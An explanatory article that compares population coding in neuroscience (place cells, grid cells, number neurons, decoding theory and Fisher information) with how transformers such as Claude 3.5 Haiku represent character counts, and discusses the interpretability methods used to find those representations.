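# Population coding from neuroscience and how transformers represent positions, counts and magnitudes

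## How brains and transformers represent quantities: the background

In population coding, many units represent a quantity together, and no single unit is enough to determine its value. Neuroscientists developed the idea to explain how brains represent the direction of an arm movement, an animal's location or the number of objects in view. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of artificial neural networks, have found similar codes in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The quantity in a transformer may be a position in a text, a count of characters or the size of a number.

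A well-known example of population coding in the brain comes from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton, in *Dynamics of the hippocampal ensemble code for space* (1993), recorded between 73 and 148 neurons at once in each of three rats while the animals searched a box for chocolate pellets. They calculated each cell's average firing rate at every location, then estimated the rat's position by finding the location whose average pattern best matched the rates of all the cells over a single second. The estimate was off by about 5 centimetres in two of the rats and 2 centimetres in the third, after correction for tracking error. The error shrank as more cells were included, and single cells would have given much worse estimates. In the first rat, only 34 of the 76 pyramidal cells (the main excitatory type) carried significant information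 about location in that box, and the rest hardly fired there.

A comparable problem arises for a language model when text has lines of fixed width, as in source code, e-mail archives or court rulings. The model's input is a sequence of integers, each standing for a token (a word or part of one), and the sequence doesn't include the length of the current line. To predict the next line break, the model must estimate how many characters have passed since the last one, how wide the lines usually are and how long the next word is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They rewrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly with high probability at every width. In one prompt the line stood at 42 characters, the next word, "aluminum.", needed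 ten more, and the model predicted a line break. They found ten learned components in the model, each active over part of the range of counts, such as one from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. They compare these components to hippocampal cells in a rat on a straight track, but acknowledge that the analogy is imperfect.

### Tuning curves and receptive fields

A tuning curve gives a unit's average activity at each value of a quantity. For a neuron and a rat's location *x*, Zhang, Ginzburg and colleagues (1998), in *Interpreting Neuronal Population Activity by Reconstruction*, compute it as

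*f*(*x*) = *S*(*x*) / *T*(*x*)

where *S*(*x*) is the number of spikes, or electrical pulses, that the cell fired while the rat was at *x*, and *T*(*x*) is the total time the rat spent there. The division matters because rats linger in some places, and a raw spike count would mix the animal's habits with the cell's response. The calculation carries over to a language model almost unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues took each component's activation on every token, averaged it over all tokens at the same character count, and picked out the ten components whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count.

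A unit's receptive field is the range of values over which it is active. Receptive fields are said to tile a quantity's range when they overlap and together cover all of it. The overlap makes the estimate more precise. If the component for 35 to 55 characters and the component for 45 to 65 are both active, the count is probably between 45 and 55, and their relative strengths narrow it further. Some tuning curves have no peak because the unit's activity only rises, or only falls, as the quantity grows.

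### Neurons for direction, place and number

In 1982 Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues described neurons in the motor cortex of monkeys that fired most when the arm moved in one direction, the cell's preferred direction, and progressively less for movements further from it. The firing rate roughly follows *b* + *k* cos θ, where θ is the angle between the preferred and actual directions, *b* is a baseline and *k* sets the strength of the tuning. This tuning is broad, and a single cell's firing rate leaves the direction ambiguous because movements on either side of the peak can produce the same rate. In *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets* (1988), each cell contributes a "vote" for its preferred direction, in proportion to the change in its firing rate. The sum of the votes points in the direction of the movement well before the arm moves.

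Place cells are hippocampal neurons that fire when the animal is in one region of its surroundings. The first evidence for them was slight. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky (1971), in *The hippocampus as a spatial map*, recorded 76 units in 23 rats and found eight that fired only or mostly when the rat was in a particular part of a small platform, facing a particular way. The clearest of the eight fired only when the experimenter was also holding the rat firmly by the back and shoulder. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky proposed, based on these cells, that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a map of space.

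Torkel Hafting and colleagues reported the discovery of grid cells in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex* (2005). These neurons are in the entorhinal cortex, which borders the hippocampus. Each one fires when the rat is at any of many locations, which together form a regular grid of equilateral triangles across the floor. Neighbouring cells have grids with the same spacing and orientation but different phases, meaning that one cell's grid is a shifted copy of another's. The activity of a single grid cell is therefore not enough to determine which of these locations the rat occupies.

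Modellers predicted boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall or edge, before anyone recorded them. Stretching a familiar rectangular box stretches the firing regions of place cells along the same axis, and from 1996 onwards they proposed that this happens because place cells receive input from cells tuned to the distance and compass direction of walls. In 2008 other groups reported entorhinal cells that fire along the borders of an enclosure. Lever, Burton and colleagues (2009), in *Boundary Vector Cells in the Subiculum of the Hippocampal Formation*, then found 36 neurons in rats that fitted the fuller prediction, including some that fired at a distance from the wall. Three of these cells acquired a second firing region when the experimenters added a barrier or opened a gap in the floor, as the model had predicted. The colour and material of the walls had little effect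 on the cells' firing, and cells tested in darkness kept the same firing pattern.

Number neurons respond to how many items an animal sees. In 2002 Andreas Nieder and colleagues described them in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had learned to judge whether two displays held the same number of dots, from one to five. About a third of the recorded cells changed their firing with the number on display. On average, a cell's activity peaked at one number and fell progressively on either side, and changes in the size, density and arrangement of the dots had little effect. Training may have shaped these responses but cannot fully explain them, because *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number"* reports similar cells in monkeys with no training on number. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review, also describes number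 neurons in humans and birds, and notes that the tuning curves in all these species broaden as the preferred number grows. *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps* (2026) also describes peaked tuning in the parietal and medial temporal lobes of neurosurgical patients.

Peaked tuning is not universal, though. *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area* (2007) describes parietal neurons in monkeys whose firing rises or falls steadily with the number of dots. In pigeons, *Categorical Representation of Numerosity in the Pigeon Entopallium* (2026) found that 191 of 467 recorded neurons carried information about number, with 155 firing more as the number grew and 36 firing less. The form of the number code therefore seems to depend on the brain region and perhaps on the species, so anyone looking for "number neurons" in a language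 model should consider monotonic responses as well as peaked ones.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers add to this vector rather than replace it, the residual stream at a late layer is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added at that position.

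Layers contain attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads are the only parts that move information between token positions. For the token at position *i*, a head computes a score for each position *j* up to and including *i*:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*W*Q *x*ᵢ) · (*W*K *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, and *W*Q and *W*K are learned matrices, together called the QK weights. The head rescales the scores and converts them into positive attention weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each *x*ⱼ by another learned matrix, *W*OV, averages the results using the attention weights, and adds the average to the residual stream at position *i*. The QK weights thus determine which positions a head reads from, and the OV weights determine what it copies. In Haiku, several attention heads together produce the character count.

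The MLP works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, called its activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream. MLP neurons look more like biological neurons than any other part of a transformer does. However, many of them respond to several unrelated things, because a network can represent more properties than it has neurons or dimensions by letting the properties' directions overlap. Interpretability researchers call this overlap superposition.

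### Tools for reading a model's activations

The simplest tool is the probe, a regression or classifier trained to predict a quantity from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues fitted a linear regression to Haiku's residual stream after an early layer, and it predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5 percent of the variation. The model nonetheless does not store the count as a length along a single direction. A linear probe can succeed whenever the activations advance steadily with the count along one direction, however they vary in other directions.

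To see the rest, the same researchers averaged the residual stream over all tokens at each count from 1 to 150. They then analysed the 150 averages using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Six directions accounted for 95 percent of the variation, and in those six dimensions the averages formed a twisting curve. A curve like this, or a surface when two quantities vary, is called a feature manifold.

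Probes and principal components both require the researcher to name the quantity in advance, and it is easy to name the wrong one. Gurnee and colleagues at first tried to explain line breaking with probes and interventions alone and got nowhere much, partly because they were training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. A sparse autoencoder avoids this difficulty. It is a second, smaller network whose training task is to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary:

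*x* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a fixed direction in activation space, and each *a* is zero or positive, with nearly all of them zero for any given token. An entry in the dictionary is called a feature, and its *a* is the feature's activation. Researchers work out what a feature responds to from its activity, rather than specifying it beforehand. The ten counting components in Haiku are features from a dictionary of ten million, produced by a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that handles several layers together.

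With all of these methods, researchers only observe the model. In activation patching, they intervene by replacing part of the activations on one input with values from another and checking whether the output changes. Ablation is a cruder intervention in which they set part of the activations to zero. Gurnee and colleagues altered the model's representation of the character count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average vector for the true count and adding the average vector for a different one.

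### The proposed correspondence

The comparison between brains and transformers depends on pairing aspects of one with aspects of the other, and each pairing is a hypothesis that may hold in some cases but not others.

| In the brain | In a transformer | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | MLP neuron, or sparse autoencoder feature | Features belong to a second network that researchers train; the transformer has no separate part for each one |
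| Firing rate | Activation | A neuron's rate varies between identical trials; the same text gives essentially the same activation every time |
| Tuning curve over location or number | Average activation over text position, count or magnitude | An average can conceal dependence on something else, such as line width |
| Downstream neurons that receive the spikes | Later layers | Later layers receive the summed residual stream, without labels for the parts that went into it |

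The choice in the first row, between MLP neurons and features, affects how tuning curves can be interpreted. An MLP neuron is a real part of the network, but superposition may make its tuning curve hard to interpret. A feature usually has a cleaner curve, but this may be a product of the dictionary. A larger dictionary might divide the same range into more and narrower pieces, and the width of a receptive field would then be weak evidence about the transformer. For character counts, the evidence is fairly reassuring. Gurnee and colleagues trained dictionaries of different sizes and found features with very similar receptive fields, which widened gradually at higher counts in the same way. They also found three features that all covered roughly 20 to 45 characters but responded differently to line width, so the division into units was not completely stable.

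The second row matters for any theory that assumes noise. Much of the neuroscience is about how well a population can represent a value when each neuron is unreliable. In a transformer, activations at a given character count vary mostly because the texts differ, for example in which words are on the line. Researchers can treat this variation as noise in calculations, but they can also trace its causes, and it need not be independent across units.

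### Decodable, encoded, used

People discussing neural codes often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that a quantity can be decoded from the activity, that many tuned units encode it, and that the brain or model uses the code.

Decoding is the easiest to establish. Zhang and colleagues took 25 place cells from a rat running on a figure-eight maze, computed the tuning curves from the first seven minutes of data, and reconstructed the rat's path over the next seven. Across their two animals, the lowest errors were within a factor of two of the theoretical minimum. This result measures how much information about location the cells carry, but not whether any other part of the brain extracts it, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate question. They show that a simple feedforward network could carry out all the decoding methods they considered. This answers the objection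 that the methods are too elaborate for a brain, but it doesn't establish that the brain uses them.

Successful decoding also does not establish the form of the code. A decoder could recover the number of dots from either Nieder's peaked neurons or the sloping ones in the pigeon, so a high score would not distinguish them. Similarly, Haiku's R² of 0.985 alone would not distinguish ten overlapping features from a single unit whose activation grows with the count. Telling these codes apart requires looking at the tuning curves.

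To show that a brain or model uses a code, evidence has to connect the code with behaviour. When Nieder's monkeys made mistakes, the neurons' response to their preferred number was about 85 percent as strong as on correct trials while the dots were on screen, and 72 percent as strong during the delay that followed. This suggests that the monkeys used the code, but a lapse of attention could have both weakened the response and independently caused the mistake. In a language model, experimenters can intervene on the code directly. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions that carry the character count, the model's prediction error increased greatly only where the next token was a line break. Replacing only the activity within the six-dimensional space with the average activity for a different count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

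That is good evidence that Haiku uses its representation of the count, but weaker evidence about the ten features, because the intervention moved a point along a curve in six dimensions and would have had the same effect however one divided that space into units. Gurnee and colleagues regard the features and the curve as two descriptions of the same object. A rat's place cells, by contrast, are physically separate however a physiologist describes them. This is probably the most important difference to keep in mind when applying the idea of a population code to transformers.

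## Theory: how precisely a population of units can be read

A decoder is a rule for estimating a quantity from the activity of many units. Some decoders make larger errors than others on the same activity, but every unbiased decoder has a minimum error that depends only on the units' tuning curves and their noise. Neuroscientists derived the main results for spiking neurons. Applying them to a transformer requires deciding what counts as noise, because a transformer produces the same activations each time it processes the same text.

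### The population vector

Neuroscientists call the sum of "votes" that predicts a monkey's arm movement the population vector. In *Neuronal Population Coding of Movement Direction*, Georgopoulos (1986) and two colleagues computed it for reaches in three dimensions, from a central button to one of eight others around it. Of the 282 motor cortex neurons they recorded, 224 fitted cosine tuning. For each of these they estimated a baseline rate *b*ᵢ and a preferred direction *C*ᵢ, an arrow of length one. For a movement in direction *M*, they then took each cell's firing rate *d*ᵢ(*M*) and computed

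*P*(*M*) = Σᵢ [*d*ᵢ(*M*) − *b*ᵢ] *C*ᵢ

A cell firing below its baseline has a negative weight, so it pushes the sum away from its preferred direction. The true direction of movement generally fell within a 95 percent confidence cone around *P*.

The method works because, under cosine tuning, a cell's change in rate is proportional to *C*ᵢ · *M*, the component of its preferred direction along the movement. If the preferred directions are spread evenly, their components perpendicular to *M* cancel in the weighted sum, so the sum points along *M*. If they cluster around one axis, the sum leans towards that axis.

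The population vector can work poorly with other kinds of tuning. *Population coding in mouse visual cortex* describes neurons that mostly respond to two opposite directions of motion, so their contributions to the vector largely cancel. The population vector still beat chance, but it did much worse than more complex decoders and improved only slowly as the sample of neurons grew. According to *Simple models for reading neuronal population codes* (1993), its accuracy also depends on how wide the tuning curves are, and the best width increases with background activity.

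### Maximum likelihood

A maximum-likelihood decoder picks the value under which the observed activity would have been most probable. Suppose that the units' spike counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. If *r*ᵢ is the number of spikes from unit *i* and *f*ᵢ(*s*) is the number expected when the quantity equals *s*, then

log *P*(*r* | *s*) = Σᵢ [*r*ᵢ log *f*ᵢ(*s*) − *f*ᵢ(*s*)] + constant

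The decoder evaluates this sum at every candidate *s* and returns the *s* with the highest total.

Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2000) describe both decoders as ways of fitting a template. Plotting the units' activity in order of preferred value gives a noisy hill. The population vector fits a cosine to this hill, while maximum likelihood fits the shape expected from the tuning curves. In large populations maximum likelihood is often optimal, meaning that it is right on average and varies as little as any such estimator can. However, it requires precise measurements of each neuron's tuning curve and noise. Experimenters have widely used the cruder population vector because it requires only preferred directions.

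Sometimes the two agree exactly. Keemink and van Rossum (2025), in *Biases in neural population codes with a few active neurons*, note that this happens with Poisson noise and densely spaced von Mises tuning curves, the circular counterpart of the Gaussian bell curve. There is a similar result for a quantity on a line, such as a character count. When the units tile the range evenly, Σ *f*ᵢ(*s*) hardly changes with *s*, and only the first term of the equation matters. If the tuning curves are Gaussian, the logarithm turns each one into a parabola, and the best estimate is

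*ŝ* = Σ *r*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *r*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the preferred value of unit *i*. This is an average of preferred values weighted by activity, so here simple voting is already the best decoder. Background activity breaks the equivalence, because units far from the true value then add random votes. So do the ends of the range, where there are no units on one side and the average shifts inwards.

In a small population, which decoding method is more accurate can depend on the value being read. A cricket has four neurons that respond to the direction of slow air currents, with preferred directions about 90 degrees apart. Pouget, Dayan and Zemel (2003), in *Inference and Computation with Population Codes*, simulated these cells with Poisson noise and found that the population vector was accurate to within a few degrees. Maximum likelihood did slightly better on average but worse for some wind directions.

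Keemink and van Rossum simulated the same four-cell system and found that every common decoder was biased, meaning that its estimates were wrong even when averaged over many trials. When tuning is narrow, for example, only one neuron may be active. If it fires below its peak rate, the stimulus could lie on either side of its preferred value. The decoder picks a side at random, so its estimates average to the preferred value instead of the true one. The bias shrinks as more neurons cover the same range. Haiku's ten counting features are closer in number to the cricket's four cells than to the neurons in a cortical area, so a decoder that used only their activations might well be biased too.

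### Fisher information and a worked example

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the activity depends on the quantity:

*I*(*s*) = E[(∂ log *P*(*r* | *s*) / ∂*s*)²]

where E is the average over the noise. If a small change in *s* leaves the distribution of activity almost unchanged, the derivative is small and so is the information. The Cramér–Rao bound turns this into a limit on accuracy. The variance of any unbiased estimate is at least 1/*I*(*s*), so its typical error is at least 1/√*I*(*s*). For a decoder with bias *b*(*s*), the minimum variance is instead [1 + *b*′(*s*)]²/*I*(*s*), where *b*′ is the rate at which the bias changes with *s*. The correction is necessary because a decoder that always returns the same answer has no variance at all, however uninformative the activity.

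For a single Poisson unit, the derivative of the log-likelihood is (*r*/*f* − 1)*f*′, where *f*′ is the slope of the tuning curve. Because *r* has variance *f*, the average square of this expression is *f*′²/*f*. Menke (2026), in *A Metric for Three-Dimensional Color Discrimination Derived from V1 Population Fisher Information*, obtains the same result by a slightly different route. The information from independent units adds up, so for a population

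*I*(*s*) = Σᵢ *f*ᵢ′(*s*)² / *f*ᵢ(*s*)

Suppose that the tuning curves are Gaussian with peak *A*, width (standard deviation) *w* and spacing *D*. The slope at a distance *u* from a unit's peak is then −*u*/*w*² times its expected activity, and the unit contributes (*u*²/*w*⁴) *A* exp(−*u*²/2*w*²). Replacing the sum over units by an integral, which is accurate when the curves overlap well, gives

*I* ≈ *A*√(2π) / (*Dw*)

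With a peak of 10 expected spikes, a width of 10 and a spacing of 5, the information is about 0.5 and the error is at least about 1.4. This bound is much smaller than the width of a tuning curve, and smaller than the spacing between curves. Individual units contribute as follows.

| Distance of unit's peak from the true value | Expected spikes | Information contributed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
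| 5 | 8.8 | 0.022 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 0.061 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 0.073 |
| 20 | 1.4 | 0.054 |
| 25 | 0.4 | 0.027 |

The most active unit contributes nothing, because its tuning curve is flat at the peak, so a small change in the quantity doesn't change its activity. Units whose peaks are about one and a half tuning-curve widths from the quantity's value contribute most. Pouget and colleagues point out that people making fine visual discriminations also seem to rely more on neurons whose tuning curves are steep at that value than on the most active ones.

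A more intuitive argument gives the same bound. The population in the example fires about 50 spikes. Each spike comes from a unit with its own preferred value, and across spikes these values scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10. The maximum-likelihood estimate is their average, which has an error of about 10/√50, or 1.4. Halving the error would take four times as many spikes, from either more units or stronger responses.

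Fisher information also determines how well an observer can distinguish two nearby values. The standard measure, *d*′, is the separation between two signals in units of their standard deviation. For a small difference δ*s*, it equals δ*s*√*I*. In the example, *d*′ is about 0.7 for adjacent whole numbers. The best possible observer would tell them apart about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing, and would tell numbers three apart from each other about 86 percent of the time.

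A brain or model may need only this kind of comparison. Pouget and colleagues argue that the brain almost never has a reason to decode a stimulus explicitly, because its computations output further population codes. A sum of the activities weighted by *f*′/*f* is enough to decide between two orientations just either side of a reference. Similarly, in line breaking the model must determine whether the next word fits, which doesn't require any layer to produce the character count as an explicit number.

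### Narrow and broad tuning

The formula implies that narrower tuning is better for a single quantity. Halving the width in the example to 5 doubles the information to about 1. The population then fires about 25 spikes, but each one locates the value twice as precisely.

This stops working when the curves no longer overlap. With a width of 1 and the same spacing of 5, a value midway between two peaks produces less than one spike on average from the whole population, and about 41 percent of the time no unit fires.

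Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, showed that the benefit of narrow tuning also depends on how many dimensions the encoded variable has. If the worked example is extended to *n* dimensions, with η units per unit of volume, the information about each dimension is

*I* ≈ η*A*(2π)^(*n*/2) *w*^(*n*−2)

Widening the tuning curves by a factor of *w* makes each spike less precise by a factor of *w*², but increases the number of units that respond by a factor of *w*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of dimensions encoded. In one dimension the loss of precision is larger, so narrow tuning is better. In two dimensions, as for a rat's location on a floor, the effects cancel and width makes no difference. In three or more, broad tuning is better. Zhang and Sejnowski's general rule does not require a particular shape of tuning curve and allows for some correlated noise.

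However, Pouget and colleagues (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, conclude that whether narrow or wide tuning is better depends on how the noise covaries across neurons. Narrow receptive fields in a language model are therefore poor evidence of a precise code. Some of Haiku's counting features also respond to line width as well as to the character count, and for units tuned to two quantities, narrow fields have no advantage even in the simple theory.

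### Shared noise

So far the units have had independent noise, which averages out as the population grows. Real neurons often fluctuate together. To include this, neuroscientists use linear Fisher information, which measures what the best linear decoder can extract:

*I* = *f*′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *f*′

Here *f*′ is the list of all the units' slopes and Σ is the covariance matrix of their noise.

Noise shared between units can increase or decrease the information they carry about a quantity. Suppose two units have equally steep tuning curves and positively correlated noise. If one curve rises where the other falls, subtracting one activity from the other cancels the shared noise and adds the two signals, so the pair carries more information than two independent units would. If both curves rise, the shared noise looks like a change in the quantity, so the pair carries less. When all units in a population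 have identical slopes and every pair has a correlation of 0.1, the population carries no more information than ten independent units, however large it is.

Real populations have varied slopes, and most correlations do not impose such a ceiling. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, found that only one kind does, which they call differential correlations. In these the noise moves the whole population exactly as a change in the quantity would. If ε is the variance of this apparent change and *I*₀ is the information without it, then

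1/*I* = 1/*I*₀ + ε

Adding units increases *I*₀ but doesn't change ε, so the information never exceeds 1/ε. In the worked example, a shared jitter with a standard deviation of 1 would raise the smallest possible error from 1.4 to 1.7, and no number of extra units could bring it below 1. One source of such noise is the input. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* explains that the cortex receives its signals from a smaller population of neurons, so it must inherit their noise.

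Researchers dispute whether this ceiling matters in practice. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of mice watching moving gratings. Information about direction grew more slowly than the number of neurons. When they shuffled trials separately for each neuron, which removes correlations but keeps the tuning curves, information grew linearly. Extrapolating with the formula above, they predicted that tens of thousands of the area's hundreds of thousands of neurons would hold 95 percent of the information.

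Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion about the ceiling. They analysed recordings of 17,631 to 21,469 neurons in each of five mice viewing gratings that differed by only a few degrees. The largest noise components overlapped with the signal, but not enough to cap the information. In one mouse, the information grew without limit, roughly as the square root of the number of neurons. Their larger recordings let them measure how the noise changes with population size, whereas Kafashan and colleagues relied on a simpler assumption, so the case for a hard ceiling in this area is now weaker. Both teams still extrapolated beyond the populations they recorded, and both found heavy redundancy. With square-root growth, quadrupling the population reduces the smallest possible error by about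 30 percent, compared with 50 percent for independent neurons.

### What replaces noise in a transformer

A transformer has no spike noise. If every text with a given character count produced exactly the same vector, and each count produced a different one, a sufficiently precise decoder would never make a mistake. The theory is therefore informative only if something else acts as noise, and there are three main candidates.

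The largest source of scatter is probably context, which varies among texts with the same character count. A later layer that also represents the causes of this scatter could subtract their effects, so the resulting limit on precision applies to a particular kind of decoder and not necessarily to the model.

Part of the scatter comes from interference between features in superposition. Suppose that a component reads a feature by taking the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's direction *d*ᵢ. It obtains

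*d*ᵢ · *x* = *a*ᵢ + Σ_{*j*≠*i*} *a*ⱼ (*d*ᵢ · *d*ⱼ)

The first term is the feature's activation and the rest is interference from other active features. If 100 other features of equal strength are active in random directions in a 10,000-dimensional space, the interference has a standard deviation of about a tenth of the feature's strength. Learned directions are not random, so this figure is only a rough guide. A covariance measured across many texts already includes this interference, so adding it separately would count it twice.

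Limited numerical precision usually matters less. Many models run in bfloat16, a number format that rounds values by up to about 0.4 percent. Between 64 and 128 the representable numbers are half a unit apart, so adding 0.1 to a coordinate of 100 has no effect. But rounding has less effect on a quantity spread over hundreds of coordinates, because the errors partly cancel.

Differential correlations probably also have a counterpart in transformers. If an early layer's estimate of a rare token's length were off by one character, every counting feature would shift as though the line were one character longer or shorter. No later component could correct the error from those features alone, however many there were.

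Once the scatter is defined, discriminability can be computed directly from activations. Let μ(*c*) be the average activation over many texts at count *c*. Then

*d*′(*c*) = ‖μ(*c* + 1) − μ(*c*)‖ / σ(*c*)

The numerator is the distance between adjacent averages, and σ(*c*) is the standard deviation of individual activations along the line that joins them. The ratio describes a decoder that uses only position along that line. The best linear decoder uses the full covariance matrix and can do better. When *d*′ is small, 1/*d*′ is roughly the typical error in characters, which can be compared with a measured counting error like Haiku's. If *d*′ is inversely proportional to the count, the code follows Weber's law, which says that the smallest noticeable difference grows in proportion to magnitude.

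Sampling error can easily inflate estimates of *d*′ in a high-dimensional space. Suppose there are 4,000 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and a researcher compares two separate sets of 1,000 texts with the same count. The averages of the two sets would still be about 2.8 apart, so *d*′ would appear to be 2.8 when its true value is zero. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the direction from one half of the texts and measuring both separation and scatter on the other half.

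A trained network may represent some values more precisely than others. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, applied Fisher information to feedforward classifiers by assuming weak noise in the units. They proved that, in wide networks, optimal training concentrates the information near the boundaries between categories, and illustrated this with networks that classify handwritten digits. A transformer that predicts line breaks also learns a boundary, between words that fit on the line and words that do not. If the result extends to transformers, which Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did not test, such a model should represent the character count most precisely when a line is nearly full.

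### When a single unit's tuning curve means something

The calculations for a transformer have used distances and covariances rather than individual coordinates. This matters because rotating activation space doesn't change how well anything can be decoded. If a rotation *R* maps activations *x* to *y* = *Rx*, a linear probe with weights *Rv* on *y* gives the same output as a probe with weights *v* on *x*. The distances between averages and the scatter along the lines that join them also stay the same, but the tuning curve of every coordinate can change completely.

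Two units are enough to show this. As the count rises from 20 to 60 in the table, one unit becomes less active and the other more active. The last two columns contain the same activations rotated by 45 degrees.

| Count | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Rotated unit 1 | Rotated unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Both units are tuned to the count before the rotation, but afterwards one is untuned and the other carries all the information. With more units, a rotation can turn tuning curves that form a neat row of overlapping bumps into irregular waves. Different sets of tuning curves can therefore produce the same geometry.

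The axes matter in a brain because each neuron fires its own spikes and much of the noise arises separately in each neuron. The Poisson formula depends on this, since it assigns every neuron a variance equal to its own mean. In a transformer, the axes can matter because of an elementwise nonlinearity, a function that acts on each coordinate separately, so the choice of axes changes what the network computes. ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated clockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and rotating back still gives (0, 0).

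Each MLP neuron applies a nonlinearity to its own input, so its tuning curve can be informative. The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, so one could rotate the whole stream without changing the model's predictions if one also adjusted the scaling steps between layers and every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. Rounding and some training algorithms act on separate coordinates and may give the axes a little significance, but a bump-shaped tuning curve in one residual stream coordinate is weak evidence of a unit that the model uses. Each attention head converts its scores to weights separately, through a nonlinear function, so it makes sense to ask what a particular head responds to, but the coordinates inside its output vector can be rotated freely.

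Sparse autoencoder features have privileged axes, but these come from the autoencoder's own nonlinearity and sparsity. To show that the transformer divides a quantity into the same ranges as the features do, a researcher would need to find a part of the transformer that responds to those ranges, such as an MLP neuron that activates over the same range of counts as a feature.

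## Theory: localized codes like place cells and periodic codes like grid cells

Place cells encode an animal's location with a localized code, in which each unit has a single receptive field, so the most active units indicate the value directly. Grid cells encode it with a periodic code, in which each unit is active at many regularly spaced values, and a decoder must combine units with different periods to tell those values apart. Periodic codes can cover a long range with far fewer units than localized codes, but a small error in reading the units' activity can produce a very large error in the decoded value.

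### A worked example with sixty values

Suppose a population must distinguish the whole numbers from 0 to 59. The simplest localized code is one-hot, meaning that each number has its own unit and exactly one unit is active at a time. This takes 60 units. A periodic code can instead use three one-hot groups with periods 3, 4 and 5, for a total of 12 units. The active unit in each group gives the number's phase, which is its remainder on division by that group's period. For example, 17 has phases (2, 1, 2). No two numbers from 0 to 59 share all three phases, because no two of the periods have a common factor greater than 1 and the product of all three is 60.

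A decoder can recover the number from phases (*a*, *b*, *c*) by computing

*x* = 40*a* + 45*b* + 36*c*

and subtracting 60 until the result is below 60. The coefficient 36 is divisible by 3 and by 4 and leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 5, so it affects only the last phase. The other coefficients work the same way. For 17 the sum is 80 + 45 + 72 = 197, and subtracting 180 gives 17. If the decoder misreads only the last phase, as 3 instead of 2, the sum rises by 36 and the answer becomes 53.

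Redundancy can prevent such jumps. With an extra group of period 7, the number 17 has phases (2, 1, 2, 3). The four groups could distinguish 420 numbers, but only 60 are in use. The same misreading now gives the phases of 353, which is outside the range in use, so the decoder can detect the error. It can't yet identify which phase is wrong, because 17, 38 and 53 each match three of the four phases. Adding a fifth group with period 11 lets the decoder recover 17, the only number in use that matches four of the five phases.

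Another remedy is a coarse second code. Six units for the tens digit and ten for the last digit also cover 0 to 59, and misreading the last digit of 17 by one step gives 16 or 18. Each tens unit is localized because it is active over one block of ten numbers. Large errors can still occur at the edge of a block, where the last digit wraps from 9 to 0 and 19 can turn into 10, so coarse units with overlapping fields are safer.

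| Code for 0 to 59 | Units | Reading of 17 if one group is off by one step |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per number | 60 | 16 or 18 |
| Periods 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 2, 32, 37, 41, 53 or 57 |
| Periods 3, 4, 5 and 7 | 19 | Above 59, so the decoder detects an error |
| Periods 3, 4, 5, 7 and 11 | 30 | 17, after correction |
| Tens digit and last digit | 16 | 7, 16, 18 or 27 |

### The range of grid cells

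Grid cells that share a spacing and orientation form a module. The modules that experimenters had measured by 2008 repeated every 30 to 70 centimetres, and the largest probably repeat every 1 to 10 metres, yet wild rats forage over distances of 100 metres to a kilometre. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, proposed that the modules jointly cover such distances in the same way as the periods in the example. At position *x* along a line, a module with period λᵢ has the phase

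φᵢ = *x* mod λᵢ

where "mod" gives the remainder on division. Five whole-number periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 would take 80 one-hot units and distinguish 1,007,760 positions.

Real periods are not whole numbers, and noise blurs the phases. With periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres, the exact combination of phases does not repeat for more than 23 metres. But at 108 centimetres the phases are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 centimetres, so a decoder with an uncertainty of 1 centimetre would confuse that position with the starting point.

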